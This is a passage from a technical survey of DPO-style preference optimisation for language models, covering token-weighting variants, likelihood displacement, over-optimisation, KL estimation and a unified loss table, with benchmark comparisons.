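Inverting the fraction would not give an exact KL interpretation either. The credit depends on the sampled token's own reward, and the unit-mean step uses the whole response, so the value terms would not cancel. According to a footnote in the paper, its partition functions don't cancel and the loss is an approximation.

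The variance argument still holds because it concerns the weights as they appear in the loss. The experiments also remain valid because they test a reweighted loss, regardless of what the weights are called. In a short run, a larger weight also means a larger gradient, so the probabilities of high-credit tokens may well change more in practice. But it would be wrong to describe the credits as relaxed regularisation, or to expect them to act that way if training runs for longer.

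### What Se-DPO gains and loses

The largest gain on AlpacaEval 2 came with full fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own responses, labelled by the reward model ArmoRM:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Response length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8% | 38.2% | 1,837 | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| TGDPO | 42.5% | 40.1% | 1,882 | 40.5% | 7.9 |
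| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 47.4% | 2,215 | 43.3% | 6.9 |

Se-DPO's responses were 21% longer than DPO's, but it kept a lead of 9.2 points after the length adjustment. The fall in MT-Bench score is a more serious concern, because Se-DPO left the model a full point below the 7.9 it scored before any preference training. With labels from PairRM, Arena-Hard showed its largest gain, from 30.4% to 42.6%, and the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 41.7% to 47.2%, but MT-Bench fell from 8.0 to 7.4. *Se-DPO* breaks down the 7.4 by category. The model scored above 9 on writing, roleplay, science and the humanities, but only 4.5 on reasoning, 4.6 on coding and 3.9 on mathematics. The paper gives no such breakdown for DPO, so the size of the drop in each category is unknown. Anyone who tries Se-DPO should test the model on mathematics and code before relying on a better chat score.

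On the smaller models, the researchers trained Se-DPO with LoRA, which updates only small added matrices. Se-DPO beat DPO by 3.2 to 5.6 points on both chat benchmarks and roughly tied with TGDPO. On Llama 3.2 3B, TGDPO scored higher than Se-DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (35.8% to 34.2%) and lower on Arena-Hard (25.4% to 28.8%). The DPO and TGDPO scores on these two benchmarks match those in the TGDPO paper to the decimal, so the researchers probably copied them rather than retraining the models.

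*Se-DPO* supports its claim about drift by freezing the credits at the end of the warm-up, which raised DPO's score on Llama 3.2 3B by only half a point. But the warm-up ends 4% of the way through a run, which is about the worst time to freeze them. TGDPO's scores are also frozen, but because they come from a finished model, they worked about as well as live ones in the comparison above. The advantage of live credits may be mostly shorter training. Se-DPO added about 7% to DPO's training time, while TGDPO needs a complete DPO run first.

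### Learning a mask from the reference model

SparsePO, from Christopoulou and colleagues, also learns its weights, but it reads them from the frozen reference model. At each position, a single linear unit per layer turns the reference model's hidden state into a number, with negative values set to zero. A final linear unit combines the layers into the mask $m_t$, again with negative values set to zero. With one mask for everything, the loss is

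$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_t m^w_t h^w_t - D_m(y_w)\Big] - \beta\Big[\sum_t m^l_t h^l_t - D_m(y_l)\Big]\Big),$$

where $D_m(y)$ is the sum over positions of $m_t$ times the reverse KL. A variant learns separate masks for the log-ratios and the KL terms.

The mask multiplies $\beta$ in both the objective and the loss, so a small mask value means a looser penalty. Se-DPO lacks this consistency between objective and loss. The consistency holds only if the mask depends on the prefix alone, so the hidden state has to come from the position that predicts the token, before the model has read that token. The KL terms differ from TDPO₁'s in the same way as those in TIS-DPO, so the loss does not reduce to TDPO when every mask value is 1, although Christopoulou and colleagues say that it does.

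The policy cannot change its own mask because the mask's inputs are frozen, but the mask's parameters still train on the preference loss. Nothing normalises the mask's values. Christopoulou and colleagues say these lie between 0 and 1, but the final unit has no upper limit, so the mask can inflate the margin. They first tried separate mask networks for chosen and rejected responses but dropped them because the networks overfitted, as one would expect when the weights depend on which response won.

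The learned masks also changed during training. When GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews, about 80% of the log-ratio mask was zero at first, but in some runs that share fell to 20% by the end. The mask picked out phrases such as "watch it again". For programs, where almost any token can break the code, far fewer mask values were zero.

SparsePO had mixed results. Pythia 1.4B, trained on the Anthropic dialogues, averaged 6.65 on a set of reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks with SparsePO and 5.74 with DPO, both below its score of 7.22 before preference training. StarCoder-1B solved 64.8% of the MBPP problems within 100 attempts with SparsePO and 62.4% with DPO, but SparsePO did slightly worse on the first attempt. The mask is tiny, but the method needs the reference model's hidden states at every layer, which are impractical to store in advance.

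The paper's simpler variant, MaPO, averages the reference model's standardised activations to get the weights instead of learning them. As printed, the weights sum to zero over every response, so some must be negative and would train the model in the wrong direction.

### Keeping the tokens that the policy finds unlikely

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, use nothing but the policy's probabilities. Their method keeps a token if its probability is at or below the average token probability of its response, and drops it otherwise. With $S_w$ and $S_l$ for the tokens it keeps, the main version changes SimPO's loss to

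$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|S_w|}\sum_{t\in S_w}\log\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid s^w_t) - \frac{\beta}{|S_l|}\sum_{t\in S_l}\log\pi_\theta(a^l_t\mid s^l_t) - \kappa\Big).$$

A second version sums $\beta h_t$ over the same tokens inside the DPO loss. Neither needs any extra computation.

A few tokens produce most of the gradient in a response. They tend to have low probability, since the gradient of $\log\pi$ is the gradient of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$. Yoon and colleagues take a large gradient as a sign that a token carries preference information, but it shows only that the model gave the token a low probability. Better evidence for their view is that when they trained SimPO on high-confidence tokens alone, the loss separated the pairs just as well but the win rate did not improve.

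The rule misses errors to which the policy assigns a high probability. Suppose the rejected response is "The answer is 54" and the policy gives its four tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.3. The average is 0.74, so the rule keeps only "54". If the policy instead gives "54" a probability of 0.9, the average rises to 0.89 and the rule keeps only "answer".

The selection is a hard cut-off, so no gradient flows through it, but each training step can change which tokens are selected at the next. A chosen token drops out once its probability has risen far enough, which limits how far training can raise it, whereas a rejected token stays selected as its probability falls, so the selection doesn't limit how far training can lower it. The share of tokens selected rose from about 40% at the start to 45% on Mistral 7B and 49% on Llama 3 8B.

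Yoon and colleagues compared ConfPO with random token selection, a control that most token-weighting papers lack. Selecting the same share of tokens at random gave length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores of 23.3% on Mistral 7B and 24.0% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 27.1% and 27.0% for SimPO and 28.9% and 28.3% for ConfPO. So the choice of tokens matters, although most of the gap between ConfPO and random selection exists because random selection scores below SimPO. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, ConfPO gained only 0.3 points over SimPO. The DPO version gained 4 to 5 points, but its baselines were public DPO checkpoints that another team had trained.

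In an independent comparison by Lai and colleagues on dialogues for autistic children, however, ConfPO did worse than DPO. Across three models, it avoided agreeing with wrong answers 68% to 73% of the time, compared with 79% to 87% for DPO. Only about 60% of the tokens that mattered were low-confidence. The responses were also very short, so selecting the wrong tokens does more harm.

### Discounting tokens that look mislabelled

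*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats unlikely tokens in almost the opposite way. Zhu and colleagues assume that some labels are wrong, and reason that a wrong label does most harm where the gradient is large. They choose token weights that minimise a bound on the bias that flipped labels add to the gradient, with a penalty for departing from equal weights. The resulting weight is proportional to $e^{-\lambda\eta\|\nabla\delta_t\|}$, where $\eta$ is the probability that the label is flipped and $\delta_t = h^w_t - h^l_t$ compares the two responses at position $t$.

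Nobody knows $\eta$, and computing a gradient for each token is expensive, so the method substitutes a rank. It sorts all the token probabilities in the batch and finds the percentile of the chosen token, $F^w_t$, and of the rejected token at the same position, $F^l_t$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight and loss are

$$w_t = a\,e^{-\rho(F^l_t - F^w_t)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t w_t\,\delta_t\Big).$$

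If the policy assigns the rejected token a much higher probability than the chosen one, the method lowers the weight, on the assumption that the label may be wrong. (The caption of the paper's overview figure has the opposite sign in the exponent, which would raise the weight instead.) The substitute is rough. Its correlation with the quantity it replaces was 0.45 over 8,752 tokens, and tokens at the same position may be unrelated once the two responses diverge.

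The model's current predictions determine how much weight each label gets. A chosen token gains weight if it becomes more likely and loses weight if its probability fails to rise, which works against DPO's extra weight on wrongly ranked pairs. Zhu and colleagues block the gradient through the weights, and using ranks limits this feedback loop. With their settings, $a = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.3$, every weight lies between 1.11 and 2.02. The effective $\beta$ is therefore about 1.5 times DPO's, so a fair baseline would be DPO with every weight fixed at 1.5.

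The theory guarantees an improvement under randomly flipped labels only when the flip rate exceeds the average probability the model assigns to the wrong response. That probability is one half when training starts, so the guarantee does not apply until later in the run.

In tests with 30% of the AlpacaFarm labels flipped, Llama 2 7B had a win rate of 67.6% with PORT, 56.8% with DPO and 64.8% with SamS, a method that selects which pairs to train on. On Qwen3 4B, PORT and SamS both had win rates of about 54%. As the share of flipped labels in the Anthropic data rose from 20% to 40%, the share of safe responses fell from 0.45 to 0.38 with DPO, but only from 0.56 to 0.53 with PORT. PORT needs no extra forward or backward pass, but it needs several pairs in each batch to rank the tokens. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 39.1% with one pair per batch and 44.3% with 16.

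### Penalising rejected tokens that have become more likely

Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, leave the DPO loss alone and add a penalty on the rejected response. Each rejected token gets a risk score $r_t = g(h^l_t)$, where $g$ is a function that is never negative, such as $\max(0, h)$ or its smooth version, softplus. A token counts as high-risk if its score reaches the median plus a multiple $q$ of the typical distance from the median:

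$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \frac{\lambda\alpha_k}{|\Omega|}\sum_{t\in\Omega} r_t, \qquad \Omega = \big\{t : r_t \ge \mathrm{med}(r) + q\,\mathrm{med}\,|r - \mathrm{med}(r)|\big\}.$$

The factor $\alpha_k$ grows over the run, so the penalty is weakest early in the run, when the scores are least reliable. The loss pushes down the probability of high-risk tokens harder than DPO does, although Ji and Wan say that the method "down-weights" these tokens.

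This loop corrects itself because penalising a token makes it less likely, which lowers its score. With $\max(0,h)$, the penalty disappears once the token is back at its reference probability. However, $\max(0,h)$ can also spread the penalty over the whole response, which softplus avoids. DPO makes most rejected tokens less likely, so more than half of the scores are often exactly zero. The threshold is then also zero, so every token counts as high-risk and is included in the average.

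Ji and Wan report that TLRS-DPO achieved an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 73.4%, compared with 62.8% for DPO and 71.0% for T-REG, using about 5% more GPU time. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.3% to 67.5%. When 20% of the labels were flipped, performance fell by 2.9% for TLRS-DPO and 8.7% for DPO. The ablations are a reason for caution, because removing the token scores should leave ordinary DPO, yet that version scored 75.1% on a subset of GSM8K where DPO scored 72.4%.

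### Sparing rejected tokens that help the chosen response

A rejected response can contain correct steps, and a token in one of them may have become more likely for good reason, but TLRS-DPO would make it less likely again. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, try to protect such tokens. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of a rejected token's log-probability and $g^+$ a gradient that represents the chosen response. Making the rejected token less likely moves the parameters along $-g_t$, which to first order changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to $-\langle g_t, g^+\rangle$. If $\langle g_t, g^+\rangle$ is large and positive, penalising the token also makes the chosen response less likely.

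The method takes the larger of two inner products, one with the paired chosen response and one with the average over all chosen responses, and calls the result $s_t$. Chosen tokens keep a weight of 1, and each rejected token gets

$$w_t = \sigma\Big(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t h^w_t - \beta\sum_t w_t h^l_t\Big).$$

In one rejected answer about chemistry, the word "acid" got a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong. The formula limits weights to between 0.27 and 0.73, so it cuts the penalty on every rejected token by at least a quarter.

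GAW-PO computes its token weights once, from the model's own gradients at the starting checkpoint, and then freezes them. This prevents feedback, but the weights become stale during training, which is the problem Se-DPO was designed to fix. The gradients are taken from a small adapter attached to the model. Computing the weights for 209,000 pairs took 63 GPU-hours, about one and a half times as long as a training run, but later runs on the same data can reuse them.

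On Olmo 3 7B, GAW-PO averaged 41.99 over 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, code and knowledge, compared with 41.34 for TIS-DPO and 41.02 for DPO. However, GAW-PO was trained with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and DPO with $2\times10^{-6}$. When Dutulescu and colleagues trained both at the higher rate, the two methods performed similarly at the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, so the learning rate probably explains much of GAW-PO's lead over DPO.

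The difference at small $\beta$ is more convincing. DPO peaked at about $\beta = 0.02$ and lost nearly all its ability at 0.002, where GAW-PO had its best average. Controls at that setting show how much comes from weakening the rejected side as a whole:

| Weights on rejected tokens, β = 0.002 | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (code) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-aligned | 47.82 | 75.35 |
| All equal to 0.489 | 45.73 | 62.40 |
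| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.46 | 53.88 |

Roughly halving the penalty on every rejected token, without identifying which ones matter, was enough to prevent the collapse. The smaller penalty leaves a net upward push on the probability of any opening the two responses share, much like the supervised terms that limited forgetting in earlier comparisons. Gradient alignment added another 2.1 points, more than half of them from HumanEval+. Scores on that benchmark varied widely between versions of GAW-PO, however. A version that compared tokens with two average gradients instead of one scored 63.0, and a version with four scored 75.6.

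## Recognising when the KL penalty is not holding

A collapse like DPO's at $\beta = 0.002$ need not show up in the training loss, which depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. To find out whether the policy is still close to its reference, a team has to log other quantities:

| Quantity | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of chosen responses | Falls steadily | Probability is moving to responses outside the pair |
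| Log-ratio of rejected responses | Falls far more than the chosen one rises | Training lowers the loss mainly by suppressing rejected responses |
| Reverse KL on fresh samples | Rises while quality is flat or falling | The policy is over-optimising |
| Length of fresh samples | Rises while quality is flat | The policy has learned to favour length |
| Quality on held-out prompts, plotted against KL | Has passed its peak | An earlier checkpoint is better |

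Fresh samples are responses that the current policy generates during the run, preferably to held-out prompts. The first two rows need only the dataset's pairs, so they take almost no extra compute. They are also the easiest to misread, because implicit rewards often fall even when training is going well.

The numbers that training scripts usually print are less useful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compared many checkpoints and found that, among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate.

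### When both responses become less likely

In the running example, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −41.0 and the rejected response −38.0. These two policies have exactly the same DPO loss:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | −40.0 | −38.6 | 1.6 |
| Second policy | −46.0 | −44.6 | 1.6 |

Both responses are about 400 times less likely under the second policy than under the first.

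*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for runs in which the loss falls but the chosen responses also become less likely on average. The paper calls the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse responses. A single hundred-token response has so little probability that losing all of it would make no visible difference. The danger is that similar responses may also lose probability.

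To see where the probability goes, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement and allow a one-token answer. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
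|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

When the two answers in a pair had similar meanings, the displaced probability tended to go to tokens with the opposite meaning. Displacement also occurred with IPO and in base models that skipped the fine-tuning step, so fine-tuning on the chosen responses cannot fully explain it.

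### Why similar pairs do the damage

A language model scores each token by the inner product of its hidden state with a vector for that token. A DPO step moves the hidden state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two have in common cancels. Suppose "No" is chosen over "Never", and the tokens have made-up vectors whose first number stands for agreement, with (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 0) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1). Moving the hidden state by that amount leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers "Never" by 2 and raises "Yes" by 2. If the probabilities start at 60% for "No", 10% for "Never" and 30% for "Yes", they end at 21%, 0.5% and 78%, so "Yes" becomes the most likely token even though the margin between "No" and "Never" has grown.

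This leaves out the update to the token vectors, which favours the chosen token. Razin and colleagues prove that in this one-token setting, the chosen token could never become less likely if the hidden state stayed fixed.

For longer responses, they measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen and rejected responses. Then

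$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. Computing the score takes one forward pass over the dataset. The score uses sums of hidden states over tokens, and almost all hidden states have positive inner products with one another, so pairs with long rejected responses tend to score high. Razin and colleagues therefore use averages instead of sums when filtering.

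They tested the score by training on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five points in its range. Training on sets with higher scores lowered the chosen responses' log-probabilities more, while training on sets at the low end raised them. Neither edit distance, which an earlier paper had suggested as a warning sign, nor the similarity of the final hidden states predicted displacement.

In the most worrying result, DPO training meant only to teach models to refuse unsafe prompts made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had each model write two responses to each prompt, labelled refusals as better, and trained the model on the pairs. Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, much like "No" and "Never".

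Training on only the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs raised the refusal rate instead, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Discarding that much data may be acceptable for a narrow safety set, but Razin and colleagues have not tested the filter on general chat, where they think displacement is often benign. A team with refusal labels could first try dropping pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply, since those tended to have the highest scores.

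### Repairs to the loss

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises the chosen response for falling below its reference probability. With the extra term as *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) gives it, the margin becomes

$$\beta\big[\Delta - \alpha\max(0,\, -h_\theta(y_w))\big],$$

where Pal and colleagues set $\alpha$ between 5 and 500. While the chosen response's log-ratio is positive, this is ordinary DPO. Once it is negative, the bracket equals $(1+\alpha)h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)$, so the chosen response counts $1+\alpha$ times as much as the rejected one. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the first policy above keeps its margin of 0.16, while the second policy's margin drops to −2.34. The unequal weights also mean that the value terms no longer cancel, so the loss has no exact KL interpretation.

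With a large enough coefficient, the penalty matters before the chosen response's probability gets close to zero, contrary to one objection in *Rethinking DPO* (2025). At $\alpha = 50$, for example, a log-ratio of −0.1 already takes 5 off the gap. The paper's stronger objection is that training can still minimise the loss by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, with the chosen response at any probability above zero.

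"DPOP" usually means DPO-Positive, but *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses it for a method that adds a penalty on a generated response $y_g$ outside the preference pair. One version of the penalty is $-\frac{2}{\beta_p}\log\sigma(-\beta_p h_\theta(y_g))$, where $\beta_p$ is a separate temperature. This lowers the probability of $y_g$ without changing the preference loss.

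Another repair is to add a supervised term on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) adds the same term to IPO. The term's upward push on the chosen responses does not weaken as the margin grows, so a large $\lambda$ turns the run into ordinary fine-tuning on those responses. In the refusal experiment, a supervised term prevented the drop, but filtering the data raised refusals more.

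Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, try to keep the pair's total probability fixed instead. Suppose a model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the data contains only the preference for B over A. Moving to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 satisfies that preference without changing C. Moving to 0.1, 0.25 and 0.65 gives the same ratio of B to A but more than doubles C. Their regulariser penalises the second case:

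$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{p_w + p_l}{p_w^{\text{ref}} + p_l^{\text{ref}}}\right)^2.$$

For real responses, $p$ is the typical token probability from SimPO, $e^{a}$, because the ratio of whole-response probabilities would be unstable. The regulariser therefore holds an average over tokens steady and does not strictly conserve probability. For example, two responses that each have a typical token probability of 0.6 have a "total" of 1.2. Adding the regulariser to length-normalised DPO gives N-DPO.

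Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback. "Chat" is the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score, and "tests" is the change in the average of seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, in points:

| Method | Mistral 7B, chat | Tests | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | Tests | OLMo 7B, chat | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 18.2% | – | 18.8% | – | 4.5% | – |
| DPO | 23.7% | −2.8 | 21.7% | −3.3 | 9.0% | −1.6 |
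| N-DPO | 25.5% | −1.0 | 25.0% | +3.0 | 9.9% | +0.7 |
| DPO with supervised term | 20.1% | +3.9 | 4.1% | +0.5 | 2.7% | −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% | +0.8 | 15.9% | +1.4 | 4.4% | +1.3 |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures with every model. DPO-Positive preserved the benchmark scores but gained almost nothing in chat, which would be expected if the penalty kept the model close to where it started. The supervised baseline may be unfairly weak, because its score for Llama on the older AlpacaEval 1 is 76.4% in the paper's main table but 93.5% in an appendix.

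The evidence for the regulariser is weaker. Length-normalised DPO scored 0.7 to 1.9 points lower without it, but N-DPO's chat scores differ by 2 to 4 points between that comparison and the main table. Adding the regulariser to SimPO raised OLMo's chat score from 5.2% to 8.7% but lowered its benchmark average by about 4 points. On Llama it raised the benchmark average and slightly lowered the chat score, and on Mistral it changed little.

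Im and colleagues also found that a few tokens cause much of the displacement. On Llama, most token log-ratios after DPO lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest one in a response was typically around −10, so the minimum token log-ratio is worth logging alongside the total. N-DPO moved these outliers closer to zero on Llama but made them worse on Mistral, where the lowest value fell from −22.6 to −40.3. This may be because N-DPO's tuned learning rate was about three times DPO's.

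### Where quality turns down

Over-optimisation means that a model's quality falls while the measure it is trained on keeps improving. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this for RLHF by using one reward model as the "gold standard" and training a second, imperfect one on its labels. Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern in DPO, even though DPO trains no separate reward model.

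"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's summaries. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL grew. Runs with weak penalties peaked after about 25% of one pass through the data, then got worse while the KL kept rising. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. IPO also ended at a lower KL than DPO for the same $\beta$, partly because the two losses have different scales.

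The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RLHF also fitted these runs:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $R$ is quality and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, so a team with several checkpoints can estimate where quality will turn. Because $R(0) = 0$, the curve should describe the gain over the starting model. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so this exact formula has no special support. A win rate from 256 prompts also has a standard error of about three points, and small differences between neighbouring checkpoints are mostly noise.

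Plotting the win rate against the drop in the chosen responses' log-ratio gave the same hump-shaped curve. Quality improved at first as the chosen responses became less likely, so a team that stopped training at the first drop would stop too early. Adding R-DPO's length penalty changed the curve but did not prevent over-optimisation.

### Why offline pairs cannot bound the KL

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that a penalty measured only on the dataset's responses can leave the KL unbounded, even when DPO learns the rewards of those responses almost perfectly. Suppose every response that the data covers has an implicit reward just 0.1 too low. At $\beta = 0.1$, its log-ratio is then 1.0 too low, so it keeps only 37% of the probability it should have. The other 63% goes to responses that the data doesn't cover. If the reference model gives those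 responses almost no probability, the KL is enormous. (It is infinite only if their reference probability is exactly zero, which a softmax never produces.)

A guarantee for DPO therefore needs global coverage, which means that the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is at most $C$ for every policy and response. The bound on DPO's shortfall grows in proportion to $C$, which is extremely large for responses of a few hundred tokens.

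With fresh samples, the penalty applies wherever the policy puts its probability. Suppose a learned reward always lies between $-R$ and $R$. The optimal policy scores at least as well on the RLHF objective as the reference model does, and the reference model has zero KL. The optimal policy's KL cost therefore cannot exceed its gain in reward, which is at most $2R$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

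The data then has to cover only policies within that distance of the reference. Raheja and Pochhi summarise the condition as covering only the best policy, which is too weak a requirement. Song and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty alone is not enough when the data covers only the best policy, because a policy with a modest KL can still make some responses exponentially more likely than the reference does.

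Their remedy, the HyPO that adds a sampled KL penalty to DPO, needs fresh responses but no labels for them. On the Reddit summaries, averaged over three seeds, it lowered the KL and raised the win rate:

| Model | DPO, KL | HyPO, KL | DPO, win rate | HyPO, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 44.9 | 27.1 | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 69.0 | 49.0 | 44.4% | 50.5% |

A KL of 27 is still large for summaries of at most 53 tokens, and HyPO's win rates remained below those published for PPO. The fresh samples limit how far the policy moves, but they have no labels, so the policy can't learn from them which unseen responses are good.

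Moving probability to unseen responses can also be desirable. Song and colleagues describe three responses whose features lie on a line, with the second halfway between the first and third. If the second is preferred to the first, training moves the model along that line towards the third. If all three start equally likely, a step of one unit changes their probabilities to 9%, 24% and 67%, so the first two both become less likely. This is good if quality keeps improving along the line, but bad if the third response is the "Yes" of the earlier example. The log-probabilities look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires reading the samples.

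### Estimating the KL from sampled tokens

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so the logged KL is always an estimate. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, compare three common formulas, each computed from the log-ratio $h$ of a response sampled from the policy. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the policy gives them 77% and 23%. The true reverse KL is 0.071:

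| Estimate | If the sample is A | If the sample is B | Average | Average gradient when differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ | −0.156 | 0.833 | 0.071 | Zero |
| $h + e^{-h} - 1$ | 0.013 | 0.268 | 0.071 | That of the forward KL |
| $\frac12 h^2$ | 0.012 | 0.347 | 0.089 | That of the reverse KL |

The second formula is usually best for logging, because it is correct on average and varies less than the first. It should be applied to each token and then summed, because $e^{-h}$ can be enormous for a whole response. The first formula is still worth logging as a check. Its value can be negative for a single sample, but a clearly negative average over many samples means that the samples did not come from the policy being measured, perhaps because generation used a different temperature. The second formula can't reveal this mistake in the same way, because it is never negative.

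For a penalty inside the loss, the third formula is the right one to differentiate, even though its value is biased. Automatic differentiation ignores the fact that changing the policy also changes which responses it samples. With the first formula, what remains is zero on average, so the "penalty" only adds noise. In Tang and Munos's small-scale tests, the KL rose when they used it. The second formula does pull the policy back, but with the forward KL's gradient, so training heads for a different optimum. (Tang and Munos call this the reverse KL, because it reverses their target.)

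Applying the third formula separately to each token is still incomplete, because an early token also affects which prefixes come later. The full gradient multiplies each token's term by all the log-ratios from that token onwards:

$$\sum_t\Big(\sum_{s\ge t} h_s\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

HyPO's published algorithm uses the whole response's log-ratio for every token, which is also correct on average but noisier. Tang and Munos name TRL and Open Instruct, two widely used open-source training libraries, among the projects that these errors may affect. Anyone adding a ready-made KL penalty to DPO should check which formula the code differentiates.

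## Putting the same response pair through each loss

Most DPO variants are special cases of one formula:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell\Big(\beta\sum_t w^w_t h^w_t - \beta\sum_t w^l_t h^l_t - b\Big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss curve, $w_t$ is a token weight, and $b$ is an offset that may differ from pair to pair. DPO uses the logistic curve, gives every token a weight of 1 and has no offset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the family similarly, as surrogate losses on a score difference.

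Losses without a reference model also fit, because dropping the reference is the same as including its log-probabilities in $b$. For SimPO, $b$ is the target $\kappa$ minus $\beta$ times the reference model's gap in average log-probability.

| Loss | Curve | Token weight | Reference | Divergence term or offset | Discount | Same as DPO when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Logistic | 1 | Frozen | None | None | – |
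| IPO | Squared | 1 | Frozen | None | None | Never |
| f-DPO | Logistic | 1 | Frozen | A link $\varphi$ replaces the logarithm | None | $\varphi = \log$ |
| R-DPO | Logistic | 1 | Frozen | $\alpha(n_l - n_w)$ | None | $\alpha = 0$ |
| Length-normalised DPO | Logistic | $1/n$ | Frozen | None | None | All responses are equally long, after rescaling β |
| SimPO | Logistic | $1/n$ | None | $\kappa$ | None | Never in practice |
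| CPO | Logistic, plus a supervised term | 1 | None | None | None | $\lambda = 0$ and the reference favours neither response in any pair |
| TDPO₂ | Logistic | 1 | Frozen | $\alpha\beta[D(y_l) - D(y_w)]$ | None | $\alpha = 0$ |
| TBPO | Bregman, at every step | $1/T$ | Frozen | A baseline at each prefix | None | Responses have one token and the curve is logistic |
| D²PO | Logistic | $\gamma^t$ | Frozen | None | Per token | $\gamma = 1$ |
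| DMPO | Logistic | $\phi(t,T)$ | Frozen | None | Per turn | Sessions have one turn |
| TIS-DPO | Logistic | Stored score | Frozen | Weighted KL | None | All weights are 1, without the KL terms |
| TGDPO | Logistic | $1 \pm \alpha\hat r_t$ | Frozen | None | None | $\alpha = 0$ |
| Se-DPO | Logistic | Learned, with mean 1 | Frozen | None | None | All credits are equal |

f-DPO and TBPO fit the formula only loosely. f-DPO applies its link to the probability ratio of the whole response, so it has no weighted sum over tokens. TBPO applies its curve at every step instead of once. KTO does not fit at all because it scores one response at a time.

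### A pair of four and eight tokens

Suppose training has produced these values for a pair:

| | Log-ratios | Policy's log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen, 4 tokens | 1.0, 0.2, 0, −0.4 | −0.5, −0.4, −0.2, −1.1 |
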